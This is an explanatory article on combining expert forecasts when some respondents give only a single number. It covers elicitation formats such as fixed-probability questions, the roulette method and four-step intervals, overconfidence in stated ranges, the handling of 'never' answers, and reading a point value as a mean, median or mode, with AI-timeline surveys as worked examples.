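# Pooling expert forecasts when some respondents give only a single number

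## What is being combined, and why single numbers cause trouble

Combining expert forecasts means asking several people about the same future event, date or quantity and turning their answers into one forecast. Analysts do this for questions where data are too sparse, or change too fast, for a statistical model, such as how safe a levee is, how healthy the fish in a river are, what inflation will be next year, or when machines will be able to do a surgeon's job.

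*Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) traces the practice to two starting points. In 1907 Francis Galton showed that the plain average of a crowd's guesses, each a single number, was more accurate than the individual guesses. In 1961 the statistician Mervyn Stone proposed an "opinion pool", a weighted average of experts' probability distributions, where each distribution gives the probabilities of all the possible outcomes. Real panels often include some experts who give a single number and others who give a full distribution, and neither method covers that mix as it stands.

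### The terms

Take a researcher who says that some milestone has a 10% chance of arriving within 2.5 years, a 50% chance within 5 and a 90% chance within 10. Her answer describes a *distribution*, an account of how probability spreads over the possible outcomes: 10% before year 2.5, 40% between 2.5 and 5, another 40% between 5 and 10, and 10% later than that. (Strictly, her three numbers fix the distribution only at three places, and an analyst has to draw the rest.)

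The *cumulative curve*, or CDF, gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by each date, so it can never fall. Hers passes through 0.5 at year 5 and 0.9 at year 10. A *quantile* is the date at which the curve reaches a chosen probability. Her 50% quantile, or median, is 5 years, and her 90% quantile is 10 years. The *density* is the steepness of the cumulative curve, or how much probability falls in each year around a given date. She puts 40 percentage points between years 2.5 and 5, an average of 16 points a year, and the next 40 between years 5 and 10, an average of 8 points a year.

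A *point value* is a single number for a date or quantity, such as "about five years", given without any statement of uncertainty. A *pool* is the single distribution or probability that an analyst makes by combining everyone's answers. Suppose one researcher gives a milestone a 90% chance by year 10 and another gives it 10%. A plain average puts the pool at 50%, which neither researcher believes.

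Some of the best-known dates in AI forecasting come from pooled forecasts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each of 1,714 researchers, fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, and averaged the curves. The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047, but it doesn't show how many of the researchers would have named a year near that.

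The technical literature uses several names for most of these concepts. McAndrew and colleagues found that, depending on the field, articles use "equal-weighted", "unweighted" or "50-50" to mean that every expert gets the same weight.

### A complete answer and an incomplete one

Forecasters use the phrase "point estimate" for two different things, and much of the confusion about single numbers starts here.

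A single probability is a complete forecast for a question with two possible outcomes, such as "Will the milestone arrive within ten years?" A respondent who answers 70% has also given 30% to the other outcome, so the whole distribution is known. She may hold her 70% firmly or be ready to drop it to 50% after an afternoon's reading, and that difference can matter to whoever combines her answer with others.

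If an expert is instead asked "How many years until the milestone?" and answers "seven", she has named one of many possible outcomes without giving a probability for any of them. She could be nearly sure that the milestone is six to eight years away, or she could just as easily be someone who would not be surprised if it came next year or at the end of the century.

Findings about combining point forecasts do not always apply to combining probabilities. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field's theory and practice, notes that diversity among experts improves the average of their point forecasts but can harm the average of their probabilities. According to the same review, probabilities are also harder to elicit, score and combine than point values, but they provide information about uncertainty.

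A recent case shows why the rest of a forecaster's distribution matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest "80% time horizon" that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the work takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), and 3 among members of the public. On May 8, with more than seven months of the year left, METR, the organisation that makes these measurements, added a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The three medians don't show whether the forecasters were heading for a bad miss or had thought such an outcome quite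 likely. A person whose median is 3.4 hours may give a 30% chance or a 2% chance to 6 hours or more, and only the rest of her distribution shows which.

Point values are useful when only a best guess is needed, and there is a simple argument for averaging them. Suppose one expert expects the milestone in 6 years and another in 30, for an average of 18. If the truth is 15, between the two guesses, the experts miss by 9 and 15 years, or 12 on average, while the average guess misses by only 3. If the truth is 40, outside the pair, they miss by 34 and 10, or 22 on average, and the average guess also misses by 22. *Forecasting* states the general rule that the average guess does no worse than the experts do on average, and much better when the guesses fall on both sides of the truth.

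Combining point estimates is still common, and 29 of the 52 articles that McAndrew and colleagues could classify did so. (Their table lists 13 articles that combined distributions, but the percentage beside that count would fit 19. Both counts are smaller than 29.) But an average of 18 years doesn't help someone who must decide whether to prepare for the milestone within ten years. That person needs a probability, which neither the average nor the individual estimates of 6 and 30 years provide.

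### Where mixed answers arise

Even a well-designed survey question leaves gaps. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a poll that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents by what year they would see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence. For each probability, respondents could choose a year up to 5000 or tick "never". Somebody who ticks "never" only at 90% has given two years and shown that her probability curve levels off before it reaches 90%. Somebody who also ticks it at 50% has given only one year. That year is still more useful than an unlabelled number, because the analyst knows it is her 10% quantile.

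In the same poll, the choice of average alone moves the headline result by 41 years. Across all respondents, the median answer for the 50% year was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

Grace and colleagues asked every respondent for three pairs, so their survey is not a mixed panel by design. A panel becomes mixed when an analyst combines these answers with forecasts that other people gave elsewhere in other forms.

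Panels of economic forecasters ask for both a point forecast (a single number) and a probability distribution. The European Central Bank (ECB), for example, requests both at each horizon in its Survey of Professional Forecasters. A participant who gives only the point forecast becomes a point-only respondent. Participants who give both are also useful, because their two answers can be compared. When the ECB asked in 2024 what the point forecast referred to, most said it was the mean of their distribution, but others said it was the median or the most likely value.

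Collections of public statements are the messiest source. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, commissioned a list of predictions of human-level AI, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited version with 65 entries. The predictions included statements like "AI will not be here by 2080" and "AI will arrive in about 2045". From each statement, AI Impacts took the latest year when the speaker implied AI was less likely than not and the earliest year when they implied it was more likely than not. The 2080 statement gives only the first of these years, while the 2045 statement gives 2045 for both. Earlier analysts had instead turned every statement into a median, which could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart.

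For the edited list, the earlier method gives a median date of 2030, and the two readings by AI Impacts give 2033 and 2037. The seven-year gap is modest and the predictions are old, but the gap comes entirely from different interpretations of what people meant.

AI Impacts also found that surveys gave later dates than public statements from similar groups. It estimates the gap at about a decade, but only as a ballpark figure from a rough comparison. One plausible reason is that people with exciting things to say are more likely to speak up unasked. An analyst who adds quoted predictions to survey answers may therefore be mixing different sorts of people as well as different sorts of answers.

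Forecasts are still phrased loosely. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gathers forecasts from five kinds of expert about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people across most intellectual work. It reports that leaders of AI companies expect AGI in 2 to 5 years. The range has no probability attached, so although it looks more informative than a single number, readers cannot tell whether the chance of AGI arriving in that period is, say, 50% or 95%. They also cannot tell whether the range reflects one leader's uncertainty or differences between several leaders who are each quite sure.

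The classical theory does not cover single-number answers because it assumes that experts have quantified their own uncertainty. Genest and Zidek's standard review, *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), deals with opinions of that kind. McAndrew and colleagues list missing predictions among the major open challenges in combining forecasts, and a point value is a partly missing prediction because it gives the analyst a location but no spread.

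### Six people and a milestone

In an invented panel, six people estimate how many years remain until a milestone. Four give the number of years within which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it, and two give a single number.

| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | Single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | |
| B | 4 | 12 | 36 | |
| C | 8 | 20 | 50 | |
| D | 10 | 40 | 160 | |
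| E | | | | 6 |
| F | | | | 30 |

A panel of six experts is realistic, since more than half of the articles that McAndrew and colleagues reviewed combined forecasts from fewer than ten. E and F provide a third of the panel's evidence.

Each of the four full answers fits a *lognormal* distribution, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve. The 90% year is therefore the same multiple of the median as the median is of the 10% year. That multiple is 2 for A, 3 for B, 2.5 for C and 4 for D. Real answers rarely fit this neatly. The curves give a probability for any date. By year 10 it is 90% for A, 42% for B, 17% for C and 10% for D.

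E's and F's numbers could each mean more than one thing. E may be an engineer with a schedule in mind who thinks there is about an even chance of the event happening within six years, or she may mean that it could happen as soon as six years from now. F's thirty years may be his middle guess, a polite way of saying "not while I am working", or a date by which he is almost sure it will have happened. Giving both of them B's factor of 3 and changing only the meaning of their numbers shows how much this matters.

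| What the single number means | E's chance by year 10 | F's chance by year 10 | Plain average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest realistic date (10% quantile) | 25% | under 1% | 31% |
| Even-odds date (median) | 72% | 10% | 40% |
| Date by which it is nearly sure (90% quantile) | 97% | 50% | 51% |

The panel's answer for year 10 ranges from 31% to 51%, depending on how we interpret the single numbers from E and F. E and F may also mean different things by their numbers. If E's 6 is an earliest date and F's 30 is an outer limit, her median is 18 years and his is 10. F, who sounded more sceptical, would then expect the milestone well before E does.

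Leaving out E and F also gives 40%, but only by coincidence. In general, excluding them is not a neutral choice, because it discards what they know. Taking their answers literally puts all of E's probability on year 6 and all of F's on year 30, which assigns them a certainty that few people have about such a date. It also makes the averaged curve jump by a sixth at each of those years.

Getting from the first table to one defensible curve takes six steps, and a mistake early on passes into everything after it:

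1. Ask for more than one number. If E and F still answer their email, two further questions to each of them will do more than any formula.
2. Interpret the single numbers that remain, by deciding which feature of a distribution each one stands for.
3. Fit a curve to every respondent who gave several points, as the lognormal does here for A to D.
4. Supply a spread for E and F, with some reason for its width.
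5. Pool the six curves into one by a stated rule, of which the plain average is only the most familiar.
6. Check how far the result moves under other reasonable choices, and report that along with the headline date.

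## Asking so that respondents give more than one number

The surest way to learn how uncertain someone is about a date is to ask, but the form of the question can shift the answer by decades. An analyst who collects forecasts from old interviews can't choose that form, but anyone who runs a survey, or can still write to people like E and F, has to. Each format takes the respondent some effort and biases the answers in a known direction.

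### Three quantiles or three probabilities

A common format for AI timelines is the *fixed-probability* question, in which respondents give the years by which they think the milestone will have reached three set probabilities of having happened, usually 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents A to D in the invented panel answered this kind of question. In a *fixed-year* question, respondents instead give the probability that the milestone will have happened by each of three set dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years from now. Both formats give three points on a cumulative probability curve. Many decision analysts ask for the outer values before the middle one because they worry that a respondent who starts from a best guess will not move far enough from it.

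Neither version takes respondents much effort. AI Impacts reports in the *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers that on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it. 90% answered even the most-skipped one, about the years until machines could do an AI researcher's job. The whole survey took about 15 minutes. These respondents were paid, though, and AI Impacts had tested the questions by having people say aloud what they thought each one meant. An unpaid panel with untested questions may do worse.

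The two versions produce different answers. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one version throughout. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers for HLMI and for "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Milestone | Median answers, fixed-probability question | Median answers, fixed-year question |
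|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20, 90% at 50 | 10% by year 10, 30% by year 20, 50% by year 40 |
| FAOL | 10% at 40 years, 50% at 70, 90% at 100 | 0% by year 10, 2% by year 20, 10% by year 50 |

For HLMI, the even-odds date is 20 years away in one half of the sample and 40 in the other. For FAOL, people who had to name a year put 50% at 70 years, while people who had to name a probability gave only 10% to the next 50 years. (The fixed-year question stopped at year 50, so that half of the sample has no 50% date at all. A straight line between the other half's medians would give about 23% at year 50.)

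Respondents were randomly assigned a question, so the question itself probably caused the difference. Curve fitting can't explain it, because these are the numbers respondents typed in. When Grace and colleagues did fit curves and average them, the time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years for respondents given fixed probabilities and 34 years for those given fixed years, again a factor of two.

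The effect also appears for a more ordinary milestone, machines being able to do a retail salesperson's job. One half of the sample estimated how likely this was by 2043, and their median answer was 50%. The other half gave the year by which they thought the chance would be 50%. Adamczewski found that 2043 was at the 85th percentile of their answers, so most of them named an earlier year.

Fixed-year questions also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, and a recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), lists framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Nobody has established which version is more accurate. Grace and colleagues say they don't know, so they weight the two equally. That is fair given the uncertainty, but it makes the headline date a compromise between two groups who read different questions.

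The cause is unclear. One guess is that a fixed-probability question implies the chance will reach 90% some day, which nudges doubters towards giving a date. This can't be the full explanation, because the two halves already differ at 10%, where their medians are 5 and 10 years.

With more than a thousand respondents, the analyst can measure the gap between answers to the two versions. In a panel of six, giving three people each version would be a mistake, because the analyst could not tell the effect of the question from real disagreement. It is better to give everyone the same version, then check their answers with a question of the other kind. B puts her median at 12 years, so an interviewer can ask whether she would give a bit less than an even chance to the next ten. If she says "no, more like 20%", her two answers conflict, and she is the right person to reconcile them. Grace and colleagues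 kept to one version per person to minimise confusion, which makes sense for an online form, but an interviewer can clear up confusion during the conversation.

How the question describes the milestone also affects the forecasts. In the survey round that AI Impacts published in September 2026, the 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of every occupation, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

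### Chips in bins

The *roulette method* is meant for people who find it hard to state a 90% quantile but can easily show where they think the probability lies. The analyst divides the possible dates into bins and gives the respondent a fixed number of chips, often 20, so that each chip stands for 5% of the probability. The respondent spreads the chips over the bins, looks at the resulting shape, and moves chips until it matches what she believes.

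B might place 3 chips on the first five years, 5 on years 5 to 10, 6 on years 10 to 20, 4 on years 20 to 40, and 2 on everything later. Adding up the chips from the earliest period onward gives 15% by year 5, 40% by year 10, 70% by year 20 and 90% by year 40, which is close to the curve behind her three quantiles.

The method takes a few minutes per question and needs a board or a screen. Its great advantage is that respondents see their own distributions. In the AI Impacts surveys, people typed numbers into text fields and, as Adamczewski points out, never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to their answers.

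One weakness of this method is that the analyst's choice of bins can affect the answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people lean towards spreading probability evenly over whatever categories they see. If the analyst splits the next ten years into five bins and puts everything after that into one, respondents will probably put more chips on the near dates than they would with evenly spaced bins. The method also suits the middle of a distribution better than its tails, because with 20 chips each one represents 5%, and nobody can express a 2% chance.

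### Ranges that are too narrow

Respondents who give a range usually make it too narrow. If a respondent's 10% and 90% quantiles are honest and well judged, the truth should fall between them about 80% of the time. Researchers have tested this on questions whose answers they could look up or wait for, and the truth usually fell between the quantiles much less often than that.

The largest test, *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013), used more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns that financial executives made over ten years. Each executive gave an expected return for the coming year, a low value with a one-in-ten chance that the market would do worse, and a high value with a one-in-ten chance that it would do better. The actual return fell between the low and high values only 36% of the time, rather than the 80% those chances imply. The evidence is weaker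 than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and the decade included the crash of 2008.

Laboratory studies avoid that problem by asking many unrelated questions, and their results are similar. In Alpert and Raiffa's *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), students gave ranges for general-knowledge quantities that should have missed the true value about 2% of the time but missed it roughly 40% of the time. Feedback on their results helped, but the ranges remained too narrow. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Their participants did worst when they gave a range as a single answer, better when they estimated the low and high values separately, and best when they also gave a middle estimate.

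Suppose that B's range, with 10% and 90% years of 4 and 36, is as overconfident as the executives' ranges were, and has only a 36% chance of containing the answer. If her median stays at 12 and the distribution stays lognormal, a true 80% range would run from roughly seven months to 240 years. Nobody should apply this correction mechanically, because stock returns and almanac facts differ greatly from a one-off technical milestone, and for milestones decades away no results exist yet to test forecasters against. But students and finance chiefs both give ranges that are too narrow, so it would be odd to assume that AI researchers don't.

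One partial remedy for overconfidence is to make people consider the whole range of outcomes. In *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) had participants give a probability to every interval across the full range, much as in the roulette method, and their judgments were markedly less overconfident. The benefit carried over to ordinary 90% ranges that the same people gave afterwards.

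Another is the *four-step question*, which lets respondents choose their own level of confidence:

1. Realistically, what is the smallest number of years it could take?
2. Realistically, what is the largest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your smallest and largest numbers?

With the fourth answer, respondents don't have to construct an 80% range on request, which is awkward. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, compared this four-step format with one that fixed the confidence level in advance and found that experts were less overconfident with the four-step format.

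The analyst then has to rescale every range to the same confidence level, here 80%. Suppose a respondent says 5 to 25 years, with a best guess of 10, and is 60% confident. The usual rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives 3.3 to 30 years. With waiting times, this rule can put the lower limit in the past. If someone says 2 years at the earliest, with a best guess of 10 and 50% confidence, the new lower limit is almost three years ago. Rescaling the logarithms avoids this, and gives the first respondent a range of about 4 to 34 years. Under either method, part of the final range is the analyst's work, so the analyst should keep the respondent's original four answers on file.

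An analyst can also test a panel with *seed questions*, which ask the same people to give ranges for a few quantities that will become known within months. The analyst then counts how often the true value falls inside the range. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, note that it takes far more seed questions to judge people's probabilities for events than to judge their quantiles for quantities, which is another reason to ask for quantiles where the question allows it.

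### Protocols for a group

The formats so far need only one respondent at a time. Two well-known protocols add discussion, and they differ in what happens after it.

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts give their judgments at a facilitated meeting. The experts first receive a summary of the evidence and practice judging probabilities. Each then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, and either gives a median and quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles) or places chips in bins to show how likely each range is. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows all the curves together, and the experts explain why they differ. The group then settles on the distribution that a rational impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. The facilitator describes what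 this distribution implies, and the group adjusts it until nobody objects.

Agreeing on a single curve as a group takes a trained facilitator and several hours when all the experts are free. A confident or senior person can pull the curve towards their own view, and once the group has agreed, the curve's width no longer shows how much the experts disagreed. The private answers from the first round are worth keeping so that an analyst can pool them separately and compare the result with the group's curve.

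In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), as Hanea and colleagues describe it, each expert looks into the question, gives an anonymous estimate with reasons, and then sees everyone's reasons and a plot of their estimates. The group discusses the differences and considers why the opposite outcome might occur. Each expert then gives a second anonymous estimate, and the analyst combines these by formula, so the group never has to agree. The protocol can run by email over a couple of weeks, but it takes two rounds, and people drop out between them. Discussion can still draw the estimates together for social reasons, even if anonymity weakens this effect.

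IDEA uses the four-step question for quantities such as dates. For the probability of an event, it uses three steps: a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. If the question is how many of a hundred similar projects will succeed, the analyst can later count the successes and check them against a range such as "between 50% and 85%". But a single milestone either arrives by 2040 or doesn't, and no later observation could show that the right probability was outside the range. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge this criticism, report that many practitioners defend the bounds mainly as a way to improve the best estimate, and think that claim needs more research. So an analyst who gets a single probability for a yes/no event doesn't need to ask the respondent for a range.

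### Why "never" needs its own question

None of these formats works properly for respondents who think the milestone may never happen, unless the analyst gives them a way to say so. The raw AI Impacts data show signs of this problem. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years from now, but the mean was 1,310 years. For a 10% chance of FAOL, the median was 40 years and the mean was about 508,000. About half of the 774 people with FAOL questions received this version, so their answers add up to roughly 200 million years. One or two people must have typed enormous numbers, most likely to mean "never" or something close to it.

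The "never" boxes in Müller and Bostrom's poll are an early example of a better design. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that, of 170 respondents, 2 ticked "never" for a 10% chance, 7 for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance. Someone who says the chance will never reach 90% is giving more than 10% to the milestone never arriving. If everyone ticked consistently, 2 people gave "never" more than 90%, another 5 gave it between 50% and 90%, and another 21 gave it between 10% and 50%.

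Müller and Bostrom then left the ticks out of their averages. This hardly matters at 50%, but at 90% it removes a sixth of the sample, all from the late end. The published median of 2075 is the median of the dated answers. Counting the 28 ticks as later than any date would have moved the median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, which must be 2075 or later.

With separate boxes, the analyst still has to infer the probability of "never" from ticks. A more direct way is to split the question in two, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its April–May 2026 survey. It first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does. The median expert answered 80% to the first question. For the second, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75%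 by 2065.

The experts' dates for AGI assume that it arrives at all, to which they gave a median probability of 80%. Each probability therefore has to be multiplied by 0.8, which gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two puts the even-odds date in 2057 or 2058, rather than 2050. This is approximate because it multiplies two group medians. An analyst with the raw data should multiply each person's own answers and then pool the results.

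The remaining 20% also combines different outcomes: AGI in 2150, AGI never, and AGI that the panel fails to recognise. A question about what a panel will conclude is also easy to misread as a question about what will actually happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report and the accompanying announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, because of an error over that kind of wording. A clearer question would ask about the milestone itself and offer "after 2100" and "never" as separate answers.

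### Following up a single year

Respondents like E, who said only "six years", rarely want to fill in a form. Asking them three short questions, by email or in conversation, recovers most of the missing information.

1. *Is it as likely to come earlier than that as later?* If the answer is yes, six years is E's median. If not, ask which year would make the two equally likely.
2. *What year would surprise you because it was so late?* "Surprise" could mean one chance in ten or one in a hundred, so follow up with a number: "Would you give one chance in ten that it takes even longer?" Move the year until she agrees, then do the same for a surprisingly early date.
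3. *Could it never happen, and if so, what chance would you give that?* Then ask whether her earlier answers took for granted that it does happen.

The order of the questions matters if E is likely to stop after one reply. Her probability that the milestone arrives by year 10 depends heavily on what she means by "six years", so asking that first removes most of the doubt. If she means her median, the probability is 83% with a spread as narrow as A's and 68% with one as wide as D's. The second question, about her spread, matters more for distant dates. The probability that the milestone still hasn't arrived after 30 years is well under 1% with A's spread and about 7% with D's.

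Suppose E answers that, if the event happens, there is a 50% chance it happens within six years and a 10% chance it takes more than 20. She also gives a 10% chance that it never happens. Her overall probabilities are then 45% by year 6 and 81% by year 20, and she reaches 50% just before year 7. The correction is small for E, but for someone who gives "never" 40%, a 50% chance "if it happens" would be only a 30% chance overall.

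If a respondent struggles to name a late date, it can help to describe one and ask, "It is 2060 and it still hasn't happened. What went wrong?" People then tend to mention obstacles they had left out, and they can say how likely those obstacles are. The interviewer should not suggest a year for the even-odds date, since the respondent may simply accept it.

### The least to collect, and when to stop

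When asking for a date, an analyst should get at least three numbers: the year by which the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached, a late year by which there is still a one-in-ten chance that it has not been reached, and the probability that it never will be. The first two fix the centre and width of a simple curve, and the third sets the level at which the curve flattens out. The next number to ask for is an early year, with a one-in-ten chance that the milestone comes sooner, because it shows whether the simple curve has the right shape. The analyst should also record the exact wording of the milestone and the day of the answer, since "six years" is a different forecast in 2023 than in 2026.

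O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to press respondents for numbers at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that surveys which ask for predictions hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science, and treat respondents as if they had privileged access to the future. Their own survey of more than 4,000 researchers asked instead about attitudes and worries, and let respondents answer partly in their own words.

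Some evidence supports the concern that respondents who are required to give three numbers will do so whether or not they have a forecast behind them. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This and a framing effect that doubles the predicted waiting time suggest that many respondents were working out a number on the spot. One expert wrote to Müller and Bostrom that they could not say what a "typical human" was, although the milestone was defined using that phrase. The expert could still be persuaded to respond, and the published averages don't reflect the objection.

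AI Impacts replies that policy already rests on guesses about the future, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. That seems a good reason to ask for forecasts, but a weaker reason to insist on them. The complaint about hidden uncertainty also applies more to a single headline date than to quantiles, which allow someone to answer "between 5 and 150 years". O'Donovan and colleagues' alternative produces no dates, so it can't help anyone who has to plan around one.

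A sensible compromise is to ask once, follow up once, and offer "I have no view" as an answer. The analyst should record that answer separately from "never" and should not convert it into 50% or a very wide curve, since the respondent gave neither. Marking which numbers respondents gave only after a prompt is also useful, because the analyst can then pool the forecasts with and without them.

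## Deciding what a single number stands for

Some forecasters never answer follow-up questions, and others gave their number in an interview years ago. The analyst then has to decide which feature of the forecaster's unstated probability distribution the number describes. It may be the *mean* (the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability), the median, or the *mode* (the most likely date). It may also be a safe deadline, by which the forecaster is almost sure the milestone will have come.

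### The best number depends on the penalty

A forecaster can't work out her best single number until she knows how errors will be penalized or which feature of her distribution to report. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out which number is best under each penalty. For example, suppose respondent B's distribution for the waiting time is lognormal with a median of 12 years, and she wants to minimize her average penalty.

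If the penalty is the square of the error, a 40-year miss is penalized 16 times as much as a 10-year miss. The expert's best report is then the mean of her distribution, which even a small chance of a very late date pulls upwards.

If a forecaster's penalty is the number of years she is off by, moving her answer one year later reduces the penalty by a year if the milestone comes later still, and adds a year if it comes earlier. She should therefore give her median, the year that she thinks the milestone is equally likely to come before or after.

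If a forecast counts as correct only when it falls close to the outcome, for example within two years, the forecaster should give the midpoint of the four-year window she thinks is most likely to contain the outcome. As the window narrows, its midpoint approaches the mode of her distribution.

An expert should report a safe deadline when she is penalized more if the milestone comes after her date than if it comes before. If each year late is penalized nine times as heavily as each year early, her best answer is her 90% quantile, the date she thinks the milestone has only a one in ten chance of missing. An engineer who gets blamed for delays and never for finishing early has a similar reason to give a late date.

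| Penalty | Best report | B's number | B's chance that the milestone has come by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 17.3 years | 67% |
| Absolute error | Median | 12 years | 50% |
| Missing by more than 2 years | Midpoint of the likeliest 4-year window | 6.1 years | 21% |
| Overruns cost nine times as much | 90% quantile | 36 years | 90% |

B could honestly say 6, 12, 17 or 36 without changing her mind about anything.

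For a lognormal with median *m* and log standard deviation *s* (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time), the mode is *m* × exp(−*s*²) and the mean is *m* × exp(*s*²/2). B's *s* is 0.857, so her mode is 5.8 years and her mean is 17.3. The gaps between these values and the median widen quickly as people become less certain. A's mode, median and mean are 3.7, 5 and 5.8 years, while D's are 12, 40 and 72.

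B's best report also depends on what counts as "near". Gneiting cites a proposal from survival analysis under which a prediction of two months is reasonably accurate if the patient dies between one and four months later. If B also counts a forecast as near when it is within a factor of two, her best report is 12 years rather than 6, because the distribution of the logarithm of her waiting time is symmetric around its median. If she comes from a business that scores forecasts by percentage error (the miss divided by the actual value), her best report is 5.8 years, because that score heavily penalizes forecasts that turn out too high.

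Gneiting also simulated what happens when the reported number doesn't match the penalty used to score it. A "statistician" who knew exactly how a volatile asset price behaved always reported the true mean, while a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error and a much lower percentage error.

### What the choice does to the panel

An analyst has to run this reasoning backwards, from the number to the distribution. If E's 6 and F's 30 have B's spread, the three measures of centre give quite different people:

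| Reading of the single number | E's median | F's median | Average of all six, chance by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.2 years | 21 years | 44% |
| Median | 6 years | 30 years | 40% |
| Mode | 12.5 years | 63 years | 33% |

Treating the single number as the mode gives the latest forecasts because, with this much spread, only about 20% of the probability lies before the mode. Reading "six years" as E's most likely date is therefore nearly the same as reading it as her earliest realistic date, which gave 31%.

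The mean is also a problem for forecasts of dates, because a respondent who gives any probability to "never" has no finite mean waiting time. If an analyst enters a large number of years for "never", that number largely determines the mean. With a 1% chance of never, entering 10,000 years adds 100 years to the mean, and entering a million adds 10,000.

The median is less sensitive than the mean to a chance that the event never happens. If B gives 10% to "never" and keeps the shape of her curve for the other 90%, her median moves from 12 years to 13.5. At 40% it moves to 27.5, and above 50% she has no median date. PulseAugur's *AI experts clarify AGI timeline definitions, favoring median over mean* summarises a post by Koby Lewis on what people mean by a "two-year" timeline. Lewis prefers medians and other percentiles for similar reasons.

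The mode doesn't move at all, which is a weakness. Someone can name 2032 as the most likely year and still think the milestone will probably never happen.

### What people report when nobody specifies

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks the same people for point predictions of output growth and inflation and for probabilities over ranges of each, so economists can check what the point predictions mean. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) compared the two sets of answers in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*. Most point predictions were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution. Most of the rest gave a more favourable view of the economy than the mean, median or mode of that distribution.

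This agreement doesn't show which measure of centre people use. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on growth of 1–2%, 50% on 2–3% and 30% on 3–4%. Her median must lie between 2% and 3%, and her mean between 2.1% and 3.1%, depending on where the probability falls within each range. A point prediction of 2.5% is consistent with her median, her mean and her most likely range. A prediction of 3.4% is consistent with none of them, and is the sort of optimistic answer that Engelberg and colleagues found.

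Clements (2012) notes in *Probability Distributions or Point Predictions?* that other researchers found a similar tilt in the ECB's survey and, especially for growth, in the Bank of England's. It is hard to say which way such a tilt would push AI timelines, because an early date is favourable for someone raising money, while a late date may be favourable for someone worried about the technology.

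Engelberg and colleagues concluded that agencies should ask for probabilities instead of point predictions. Clements disagrees. His earlier work had found that the point predictions were more accurate, under squared error, than the centres of the same people's distributions. His 2012 paper examined how forecasters revised both during the year. A sensible forecaster relies on long-run averages early in the year and gives new data more weight as the year-end approaches. The point predictions followed this pattern, but the means of the distributions did not follow it well.

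One likely reason is that many forecasters don't derive the two answers from a single model. Clements cites a study of a business panel in which 51% named judgment as their most important technique. So if a respondent's single number conflicts with her quantiles, the analyst shouldn't assume the quantiles are right, but should give her a chance to reconcile the two.

*Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) gives a way to tell whether people are reporting means, medians or modes from only their point forecasts and the outcomes. If people report means, their errors should average zero, and nothing they knew at the time should predict those errors. If they report medians, the outcome should land above the forecast as often as below it, whatever they knew at the time. No exact check of this kind exists for the mode, so the paper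 uses an approximate one based on outcomes that land within a narrower and narrower window around the forecast.

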